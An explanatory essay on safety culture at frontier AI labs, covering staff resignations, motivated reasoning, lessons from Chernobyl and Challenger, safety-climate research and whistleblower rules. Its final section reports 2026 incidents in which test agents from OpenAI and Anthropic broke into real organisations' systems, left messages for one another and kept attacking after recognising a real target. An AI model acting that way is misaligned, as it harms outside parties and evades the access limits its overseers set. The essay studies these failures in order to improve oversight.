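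On Ana and Ben's figures, if five years of waiting lowered the risk steadily from 5% to 2%, each day of waiting would lower it by about 1 in 61,000, or one three-thousandth of the original 5%. A safety researcher whose work happened to bring the system forward by a day would need to reduce the risk by more than that to leave the world safer. An excellent safety researcher might manage this, but a capability researcher who brought the system forward by a day and contributed nothing to safety would increase the risk.

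The answer depends heavily on what people would do with the extra time. If a five-year wait lowered the risk only to 4.5%, a day of added speed would do a sixth as much harm. 80,000 Hours also describes a possible benefit of moving faster now. If computing power keeps accumulating while research stands still, later progress may be more sudden, leaving less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. So the third premise may well hold for someone in alignment research, but is much harder to defend for someone who makes models larger and more capable.

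### Laboratories founded out of concern

People have founded companies on the same argument. OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015, partly out of fear that Google, which owned DeepMind, would control advanced AI. Some senior staff left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic has presented itself ever since as the more safety-minded company (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and a month later announced Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to release no product before a safe superintelligence (AI far more able than people), so that commercial pressure would not set their priorities. They also intended to advance capabilities as fast as possible, provided safety stayed ahead.

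A favourable reading is that such companies raise standards. In 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", an early safety framework, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents within about a year. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them. Government pressure may also have played a part, since the British government asked leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. According to TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Anthropic abandoned a commitment in its policy in February 2026, one that had not depended on what its rivals did. If the policy did influence competitors, they may now abandon commitments too.

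The unfavourable reading is that each company added a competitor. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge describes a series of laboratories, each founded to stop the previous one from winning, although all the founders considered a race between companies that distrusted each other the worst case. By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic hoped for a valuation approaching $2 trillion and OpenAI for more than $1 trillion. Both were reportedly also working on more powerful models.

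Both readings can be true, because a company can improve its rivals' written rules while giving them a reason to hurry. It has to stay near the frontier to influence those rules. The overall effect depends on what Anthropic's founders would have done otherwise. Had they stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it safer, faster or both. The added competition is easier to observe than any reduction in risk. Safe Superintelligence's plan avoids customers, but the company still has to compete for skilled researchers, investors and computing power.

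### The people who left

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024. He said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He joined Anthropic later that month, so he was objecting to OpenAI more than to frontier AI work in general.

Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, announced his resignation on 9 February 2026 in a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote little about the company beyond remarking on how hard it is to let values govern actions. The Independent points out that he was writing about "interconnected crises", not AI alone. Anthropic told CNN that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its wider safeguards.

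Two days later, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in a New York Times essay. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) groups her resignation with Sharma's departure, but her complaint was different, and such departures should not all be counted as warnings about human extinction. Hitzig objected to OpenAI's advertising plans because users had confided medical fears and religious beliefs to ChatGPT, and she feared that the company could use this information to manipulate them.

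*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a statement that Coxon posted on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but felt they had to build such AI first because nobody else would act responsibly. He thought that gamble required "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". He also thought that agreements between American laboratories were increasingly feasible, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

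A conversation about Anthropic's plans for the following year settled his decision. According to 虎嗅网, some of those involved no longer expected regulation to arrive in time or countries to agree on anything soon enough. He also feared future models, which he thought might soon produce research ideas as good as his colleagues' and need almost no human direction.

According to Gonzales, Coxon left Anthropic even though he did not think it was cutting corners on safety, and he told WIRED that it was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. He feared that pressure from rivals would eventually make even a careful company cut corners. Moving from OpenAI to Anthropic could therefore address his worries about how responsible his employer was, but not about the race between companies.

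### Agreeing with Coxon and staying

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes a reply in which Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Marks agreed that developers think their technology could cause human extinction, and said he works at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make that less likely.

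The three premises help to explain how Coxon and Hubinger could both have chosen sensibly despite making opposite decisions. Even if they agreed completely about the danger, they had different jobs. Coxon worked on pretraining, which directly increases capability, and 80,000 Hours considers larger training runs one of the main causes of acceleration. Hubinger works on alignment, which probably speeds up progress less and improves safety more.

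Their jobs don't fully explain the disagreement, since Coxon could have asked to move to a safety team. He also thought that no private company should start this gamble, and that researchers should use the moment to demand different conditions. Resigning gave him a far larger audience than he would probably have had as an employee. According to Fortune, his post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's.

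### Who remains

Staff joining or leaving a laboratory can change its average estimate of risk even if nobody changes their mind, which is called a selection effect. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 people, of whom 200 put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and 800 put it at 2%. The average is 5.6%. If half of the worried group and a tenth of the others leave, 820 people remain and the average falls to 4.2%. Managers who then surveyed their staff would get a more reassuring answer, although the technology had become no safer.

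Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, only about 16 remained. He thought the others had given up one by one. His count is one former employee's estimate, and it gives little information about replacements.

There are also signs that some of those who left were already at odds with their colleagues. In November 2023, more than 700 employees signed a letter supporting Sam Altman, whom OpenAI's board had just dismissed as chief executive. Quartz reports that Leike, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, all of whom later left, were missing from an early copy with 702 names. They may have signed a later version, and support for Altman is at best a rough measure of attitudes to risk.

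The selection effect can be reversed when a company attracts worried people faster than it loses them. Leike and Jeff Wu, who were on the same alignment team at OpenAI, both left for Anthropic, so their concern moved from one frontier laboratory to another, though Wu later left Anthropic too. Experience can also make people more worried, as it did Coxon. Marks writes that at AI developers, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", whereas one would expect the opposite if worried people left early and complacent people rose. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their most capable internal models could be released safely.

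Staff who remain at frontier laboratories may still be worried about the risk. Whether people leave may depend more on how much risk they will accept than on how much they think there is. Suppose that 100 people all put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and that the 40 who find this unacceptable resign. The average estimate stays at 10%, but everyone left is willing to continue at that risk. A survey of probability estimates alone would not detect the change.

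### How a job can shape belief

Working at a laboratory may also change what people think. Motivated reasoning is the tendency to judge evidence less strictly when it supports a conclusion one wants to be true. Someone whose income and friendships depend on building AI has reasons to want to believe that building it is right.

Staff at frontier laboratories can earn a great deal of money. Part of their pay is equity, a share of the company that usually "vests", or becomes theirs, in stages as they stay. 80,000 Hours reports that some people stay longer than they think they should because of these "golden handcuffs". Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, although he kept his equity in OpenAI. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which at the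 time tied such agreements to keeping vested equity. He eventually kept his equity. Legal protection for staff who speak up affects how much people risk by making such choices.

Experiments outside AI show that people's interests can bias their judgement even when they try to be accurate. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes experiments in which students were randomly assigned the role of plaintiff or defendant in the same lawsuit and earned money for correctly predicting the judge's award. Plaintiffs predicted about $14,500 more than defendants on average. The gap was much smaller when students learned their role only after reading the case. Because the roles were random, the gap cannot have come from different kinds of people choosing different sides.

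This happens to professionals too. Max Bazerman, Loewenstein and Don Moore (2002), in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, gave ambiguous accounts to 139 auditors. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for another firm. George Akerlof and William Dickens (1982), in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance*, set out a model closer to the case of AI, in which workers in a dangerous industry persuade themselves that it is safe, because believing otherwise is unpleasant, and then decline to buy protective equipment when it becomes available.

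There is only slight evidence that owning equity leads laboratory employees to play down the chance of catastrophe. In the 2024 University College London survey, industry researchers were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI, but that difference could equally come from who chooses to work in industry. Marks's remark about senior employees counts against the idea, because senior people usually hold the most equity. Some critics suspect the opposite bias, that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful.

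An employee can also keep working without playing down the danger, for the reason Carla gives. Wu describes both patterns. According to 虎嗅网's summary, he found that OpenAI emphasised the benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic emphasised the danger and told a story about irresponsible competitors. Both stories end with the company building more powerful models. Coxon considered Anthropic the more responsible employer but saw what he called "excessive paranoia" there about OpenAI and China. Kokotajlo uses the term "moral debt" for people gaining power by advancing a technology they fear while promising to use that power well later.

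This means that employees are poorly placed to judge the premises on which their own jobs depend, though the argument for joining may still be right. Rivals may really be less careful, and a conclusion can be true even when people have a financial interest in it. The lawsuit experiments suggest a partial remedy, which is to write down, before accepting an offer, what evidence would be a reason to leave.

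### Exhaustion

People also leave because they are worn out. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) reports that some OpenAI and Anthropic employees described development pushes that could last weeks and require more than 90 hours of work a week.

Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab formerly of OpenAI, gave up her post in July 2026 after prolonged stress and health problems. She told colleagues that she could no longer keep up with a start-up's pace and that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life. IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report, presents her case alongside those of Fidji Simo of OpenAI and Greg Yang of xAI, who also moved to advisory roles. Both had diagnosed illnesses, so their cases are weaker evidence about the effects of working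 hours.

These cases show that exhaustion is a problem but not how common it is. Exhaustion makes resignations harder to interpret, because a tired employee may leave without having changed any belief about AI, and a worried employee may blame tiredness to avoid a public quarrel. Long hours could also make those who stay less cautious. Someone working 90 hours a week has little time to reconsider whether the work is a good idea, or to examine a strange test result just before a release.

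## What safety culture is and how it is measured

Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how much weight safety gets in an organisation's daily work. Whether a company deals with a strange test result just before a release, for example, depends largely on this culture. One alert engineer is not enough, because someone has to report the result, someone with authority has to listen, and the company has to be willing to move the date.

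### Where the term comes from

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident, in which a reactor at the nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. The term spread quickly without an agreed meaning, so the group wrote a fuller account, *Safety Culture* (1991). It defines safety culture as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that makes safety issues an overriding priority, so that they "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

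The group divided safety culture into two parts. The first is the framework of policies, funding, training and rewards that managers provide. The second is how staff respond to it, by questioning what they are doing, working carefully and telling others what they find. The group expected managers everywhere to reply that they did all this already, so it added long lists of questions for organisations to ask themselves. The questions include whether staff follow procedures even when a quicker method is available, whether there is a clear limit on overtime, and whether managers use a safety-related delay to a reactor's start-up to show that safety comes first. An AI laboratory could ask itself the same questions. The 90-hour weeks that some OpenAI and Anthropic employees describe would count against those companies on overtime.

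Safety culture still has no universal definition, according to *What is safety culture?*, a guide from RSSB, Britain's rail safety body. One popular version is "the way we do things around here". The IAEA's definition covers only good cultures, so a careless plant would have no safety culture. In the looser usage now common, every organisation has a safety culture, good or bad.

### Worry, rules and a clean record

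A company can employ many people who worry about safety and still have a poor safety culture, as Daniel Kokotajlo's failure to change OpenAI from within suggests. Worry makes a product safer only if it changes the product's design, budget or schedule. People can also work safely without being worried, as airline pilots do when they complete their checklists without expecting to crash.

Written rules are not enough either. In 1992 the IAEA's advisory group reviewed new evidence about Chernobyl and concluded that Soviet regulations had contained many of the requirements of a safety culture, but nobody had enforced them. The reactor's design fell well short of the safety standards of its time. On the night of the accident, the operators could not reach the power level that the test plan called for, so they changed the plan on the spot and ran the test at less than a third of that level. They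 had also switched off the emergency cooling system. The rules allowed this and the chief engineer had approved it, but the group still considered the length of time they left it off a sign of poor safety culture.

A good accident record can mislead as well. The IAEA holds that a plant's record reflects its safety culture "in the long term", but a plant with a 5% chance of a serious accident each year has a 60% chance of going ten years without one. In 1975, an accident at a Leningrad plant revealed major weaknesses in the type of reactor also used at Chernobyl. In 1983, staff at the Ignalina plant, which had the same type, discovered that inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. According to the IAEA, the industry made very limited changes after the Leningrad accident and had not corrected the control rod problem by the time of the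 Chernobyl accident in 1986. Chernobyl's operators did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident.

### Can good practice prevent accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that even excellent practice would eventually fail in some technologies. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a control room light suggested it had closed. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water the reactor needed.

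Perrow blamed the combination of complexity and tight coupling. He called a system complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. A system is tightly coupled when one failure quickly causes the next, leaving little time or slack to recover. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its mistakes rarely spread far, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow expected small failures there to combine into large accidents occasionally, whatever anyone did. Extra safety devices help less than expected because they add parts that can interact. He also thought managers faced a dilemma, because complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, tightly coupled ones need strict central control, and no organisation can fully provide both.

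Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied air traffic control, a nuclear power company and US Navy aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations because they seemed to do dangerous work with few serious accidents. On a carrier, authority passes during busy periods to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, lists other habits of such organisations: they investigate small irregularities, have people check one another's work, value maintenance as much as novelty, and look for causes before blaming anyone.

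Both theories are hard to test. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so it could not tell whether less successful ones had the same habits. Perrow can say of any safe plant that its accident has not happened yet. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tried to decide between the theories by studying American nuclear weapons, which had never exploded by accident and so seemed to support high reliability theory. He found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the order to launch nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer stopped them on the runway.

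Sagan largely agreed with Perrow, but good habits can make accidents rarer even if they can't rule them out. Whether caution requires leaving some AI systems unbuilt depends on how much risk remains when a laboratory does everything well. If very little remains, better practice could replace much of that restraint. Frontier laboratories may not be able to match the safety of aircraft carriers, however, because sailors repeat the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, whereas a frontier laboratory may replace its main model within months.

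### How NASA came to accept a failing seal

Perrow did not count the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 as a normal accident, because people had known about the fault for years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) how they came to accept it. She called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to see warning signs as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet.

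A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. The designers did not expect hot gas to damage the rings, but it did on the second flight, in November 1981. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, investigated, calculated that a ring could lose more material and still seal the joint, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. The next flight went well. Vaughan found the same sequence repeatedly: a sign of danger, an official acknowledgement of it, a review of the evidence, an official decision to accept the risk, and a launch. Each safe return then served as evidence in the next review, so once alarming damage became the standard for judging worse damage.

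In January 1985, after the coldest shuttle launch to date, engineers found that hot gas had blown past some of the primary O-rings. They suspected that the cold had stiffened the rubber. That April, a primary O-ring failed completely and the gas damaged its backup. NASA formally barred further launches until it had dealt with the problem, but then waived the restriction for each flight that followed.

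Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found a clear example of this reasoning. Gas had burned a third of the way through a ring's radius, and officials said this left a "safety factor of three". They were wrong to treat the damage as evidence of a safety margin, because the design allowed for no burning at all. The damage showed that the engineers did not understand the joint.

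On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching at an O-ring temperature below 53°F (12°C), the lowest of any earlier flight. NASA officials objected that a warm flight had also had damage, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private. One told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and they reversed the advice. When NASA asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

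Contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night the engineers had to show that it was unsafe, and they could not. The discussion compared only flights with damaged rings, which made temperature look unimportant. When the commission later included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

The shuttle's record was also falsely reassuring. It had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but even with a 4% chance of disaster on each flight, it would have had a 38% chance of completing all 24 safely.

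According to Vaughan, no one involved knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, and those who approved the launch mostly followed the rules. That makes the case more worrying for other organisations, because hiring honest people would not have prevented it. Hindsight can distort the judgement, since engineers constantly accept anomalies and most turn out to be harmless. It is useful to ask whether they accept an anomaly because they understand its cause or only because nothing bad followed. A laboratory would repeat NASA's mistake if it caught a model tampering with its tests, released it after finding no harm, and then treated the next case as familiar without having learned why the first one happened.

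### What questionnaires can measure

Researchers usually measure safety culture indirectly, through safety climate, which is how employees perceive their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. Workers rate how strongly they agree that, for example, managers act quickly on hazards or still care about safety when work is behind schedule. Researchers then average the answers for each team or site and compare the averages with injuries there.

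*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis of many such studies. Knowledge of safety and motivation to work safely had the strongest links with safe behaviour, but the safety climate of the whole group had the strongest link with accidents and injuries. This fits the distinction between a safety culture and worried individuals.

The effect is moderate. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke (2006) found a correlation of −0.33 between climate scores and later injuries, which means climate accounted for about 11% of the variation in injuries. If 100 workplaces were ranked by climate, at this correlation about 30 of the worse 50 would have more injuries than the median workplace, compared with about 20 of the better 50. That difference is useful to an insurer with thousands of clients, but climate scores are a poor guide to how many injuries any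 one company will have.

Injuries also affect survey scores, because people who have just seen a colleague hurt will probably rate their employer lower. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies that counted injuries from before the survey from those that counted injuries after it. For groups, past injuries predicted climate better than climate predicted future injuries. Clarke had found the opposite, with a correlation of only −0.22 for past injuries, but had mixed individual scores with group scores. Of the topics that questionnaires cover, workers' perception of their managers' commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor of injuries.

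The injury counts are also doubtful. Beus and colleagues cite an American audit suggesting that workers may leave up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses unreported, partly because they fear punishment. A workplace where people are afraid to report injuries could therefore have a poor safety climate score but few recorded injuries.

### Why the evidence may not extend to catastrophes

Unlike injuries, AI catastrophes are too rare to be a useful measure of safety culture. If five laboratories with good safety cultures each had a 1% chance of disaster per year, and five with poor ones each had a 2% chance, there would be a 22% chance that none of the ten had a disaster in ten years. Even if one did, a single case could not show that poor culture doubles the risk. Waiting longer would not solve the problem, since Beus and colleagues found that safety climate predicted injuries less well over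 longer periods, perhaps because the climate itself had changed.

Small and large accidents may also have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was managing the risk of fires and explosions well. The handrails and hard hats that prevent falls and cuts don't control the pressure in a tower. Researchers can study minor chemical incidents instead, as Payne (2010) did in *Leading and lagging* with a large sample of chemical workers, but this helps only if minor incidents have the same causes as disasters.

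Most questionnaires also cover dangers to the workers themselves. A builder who ignores a loose scaffold may fall from it, but an AI researcher who ignores a warning sign will probably not be hurt, though other people may be, much later. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, write that other dangerous industries improved by learning from accidents, whereas some AI harms could be irreversible, and a capable system might hide what it can do.

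None of this shows that safety culture matters less for catastrophes, and the accounts of Chernobyl and Challenger suggest that it matters a great deal. But case studies of disasters are also biased, because investigators rarely examine organisations that had the same faults but avoided disaster by luck.

### Scoring what AI companies promise

No frontier laboratory appears to have published a safety climate survey of its staff, so outsiders mostly have to judge safety culture from documents. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if its commitment was exemplary. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

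Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for promising to build awareness of risk into engineers' daily work and to hold regular safety drills. Anthropic scored 50% for compulsory information security training. Elon Musk's company xAI also scored 50%, for saying that it might survey employees about important future developments in AI.

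A low score means that a company has promised little in public, so outsiders have little to hold it to. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues also compared versions of the same document and found, for instance, that xAI had replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments.

The scores are much weaker evidence about what happens inside a company. A laboratory may have excellent safety habits that it has never written down, or it may ignore its written commitments. Even the regulations that Chernobyl's operators worked under would have scored fairly well. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model's tests, although the company's framework committed it to sharing the results. They also suggest that companies outside the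 frontier may write ambitious frameworks because they face less pressure to carry them out. This may explain NVIDIA's high score.

Interviews with people who work on AI hazards show how practice can differ from procedure. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) approached 37 people and interviewed eight. One said that engineers withheld details from a safety team they considered "not technical enough". A consultant complained that some companies analysed hazards mainly to placate newer recruits. Others avoided looking for hazards because knowing about them could make the company liable. In a more encouraging account, an employer paid a bonus when a failure that an employee had predicted occurred. Eight interviews conducted before ChatGPT's release cannot show how common these practices are, but a score based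 on documents would miss them.

### Why a company cannot install a culture

Kroll and colleagues argue that safety culture grows out of an organisation's history, incentives and distribution of power. Trying to create it by appointing a safety officer, running a course and publishing a policy, they say, misunderstands what culture is. Borrowing from the sociologist Susan Silbey, they write that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system that they can install. Culture affects which actions people see as legitimate, but does not by itself make them happen. A good culture lets a junior pilot overrule a senior one, but whether the junior pilot prevails depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a disaster.

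A company can appoint an official critic to argue against each release, but Kroll and colleagues point to experiments in which this did little good when others in the group knew the dissent was only a role. A critic also needs independence, information and some influence over the decision.

Kroll and colleagues' argument still leaves managers some room to act. Their best example of success is the "error budget" that Google and other companies use to keep online services running. If a team promises that its service will work 99.9% of the time, it is allowed about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Once the team has used up those minutes, it stops launching new features until the service is reliable again. Executives can usually overrule this, but doing so has some negative consequences for them. The budget works because they agreed to it before they knew which launch it would delay.

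A safety framework could do the same for dangerous capabilities by fixing in advance which test results stop a release. But no one can set a sensible monthly allowance for catastrophes the way a company can for outages. Outages are frequent, easy to measure and mostly reversible, so a company can use up its allowance and learn from the experience.

### Speaking up

A good test of a safety culture is whether staff can safely report bad news, because this is easier to observe than most attitudes and other safeguards depend on it. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School calls the relevant condition psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a superior.

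Edmondson came to the idea through a study of hospital wards, published in 1996, in which she expected better-run teams to make fewer drug errors but found that they recorded more. Her explanation was that nurses on those wards were more willing to report errors, while nurses elsewhere hid them. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she surveyed 51 teams at a manufacturing company and found that those with more psychological safety did more to learn from their mistakes. An AI company that reports many incidents may likewise be more careful than one that reports none.

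People who are willing to speak up can still fail to change a decision. Thiokol's engineers objected forcefully to the Challenger launch and fell silent only after their managers overruled them.

Contracts can also keep people quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the exit agreement Kokotajlo had refused to sign bound OpenAI's departing employees for life and forbade them to mention that it existed. By refusing, he risked losing vested equity that The New York Times put at about $1.7 million. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision allowing it to. Vox then published company documents containing such provisions, some with his signature. OpenAI soon dropped the threat to take back equity and released most former employees from the lifelong obligation.

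These agreements undermine the common practice of judging a laboratory by whether its former staff complain. Until May 2024, silence from OpenAI's former staff was very weak evidence that they had no complaints. The agreements are part of why Jan Leike's public criticism that month was unusual.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who go public after other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. The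 four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

The last of the four requests is the most contentious. Companies have legitimate secrets, some of them dangerous to publish, and an employee who misjudges a risk can do real damage. But a rule that permits only internal complaints leaves the decision with the people whose judgement the employee doubts.

Some companies have since made promises of this kind. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's May 2025 policy 90% on speaking up, because it offered anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and a commitment not to use agreements that stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. The Emirati company G42 also scored 90%, though SaferAI had helped write its framework. OpenAI scored 25%, because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but made no promise against retaliation.

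Legislators have partly addressed the letter's complaint about legal risks. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), SB 53 protects California employees responsible for assessing or managing risk if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even when nobody has broken a law. They may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act. Other California employees are protected only when they report a suspected violation of the law, including a company's breach of its own published framework.

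In the European Union, developers who sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to let staff challenge decisions about risk and to remind them every year of their protections. They also promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. Kodama and Chen add that from August 2026 employees with contracts under EU law can also rely on the Whistleblowing Directive, which makes protection from retaliation enforceable.

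These rules would have given little protection to someone like Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a law and took his warning to the public. They suit a risk assessor with evidence of a particular danger better than a researcher who objects to the AI race as a whole. They also don't require the developer to agree with a warning. Under SB 53, a large developer must send monthly updates on its investigation and response to an employee who reports a danger through its internal channel, but it can conclude that the concern is mistaken and release the model on schedule.

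## Safety culture under test in the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's computer systems during a test. Within two weeks, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported unauthorised actions by Anthropic's models. OpenAI and Anthropic later published fairly frank accounts of what their staff had missed. These accounts give outsiders better evidence of the companies' safety cultures than policy documents do.

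### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software when working as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers to find out the most the models could do. It relied on keeping them off the open internet, but this failed. The agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while looking for answers to the test, and obtained some private data.

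About six weeks earlier, in late May, one team had noticed that an agent was leaving messages for others and that agents were reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant these signs were. The security team fixed the faults it had found, and the tests resumed. Within about a week the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face publicly reported the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July.

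The test's design also contributed. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it seemed impossible, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in the earliest cases in April. The models did not have to escape from anything to reach the internet, because the test machines were connected to it. Anthropic and Irregular, a company that ran some of its tests, had misunderstood each other about this, and neither had checked. Anthropic had told the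 models that they had no internet access, so the models mostly mistook real companies for part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data and continued its attack after recognising that the system was real.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, one of the three Anthropic models involved in those incidents, had also taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. In this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

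### What the companies stopped

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and staff then decided case by case which could resume. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while the company gathered more evidence from smaller ones. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety.

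The incident was only one of OpenAI's reasons. Tests also suggested that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had committed in that framework to pausing development at this level until it had worked out further safeguards.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a practice task and the program that scores the model's attempts. Most of this training had resumed by the time of publication, but some environments were still awaiting human review.

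Anthropic had already taken more drastic measures in the spring. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, such as broken tasks or tasks a model could cheat on, and reinstated them only once they were fixed. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Staff could return to their old projects only after their team met strict criteria, which most teams had done by early summer.

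### Warnings that did not get through

OpenAI seems to have missed warnings in two ways. In May, the people who saw the warning signs were not the ones who later decided whether testing could resume. That was mainly a communication failure, which better incident records could help prevent.

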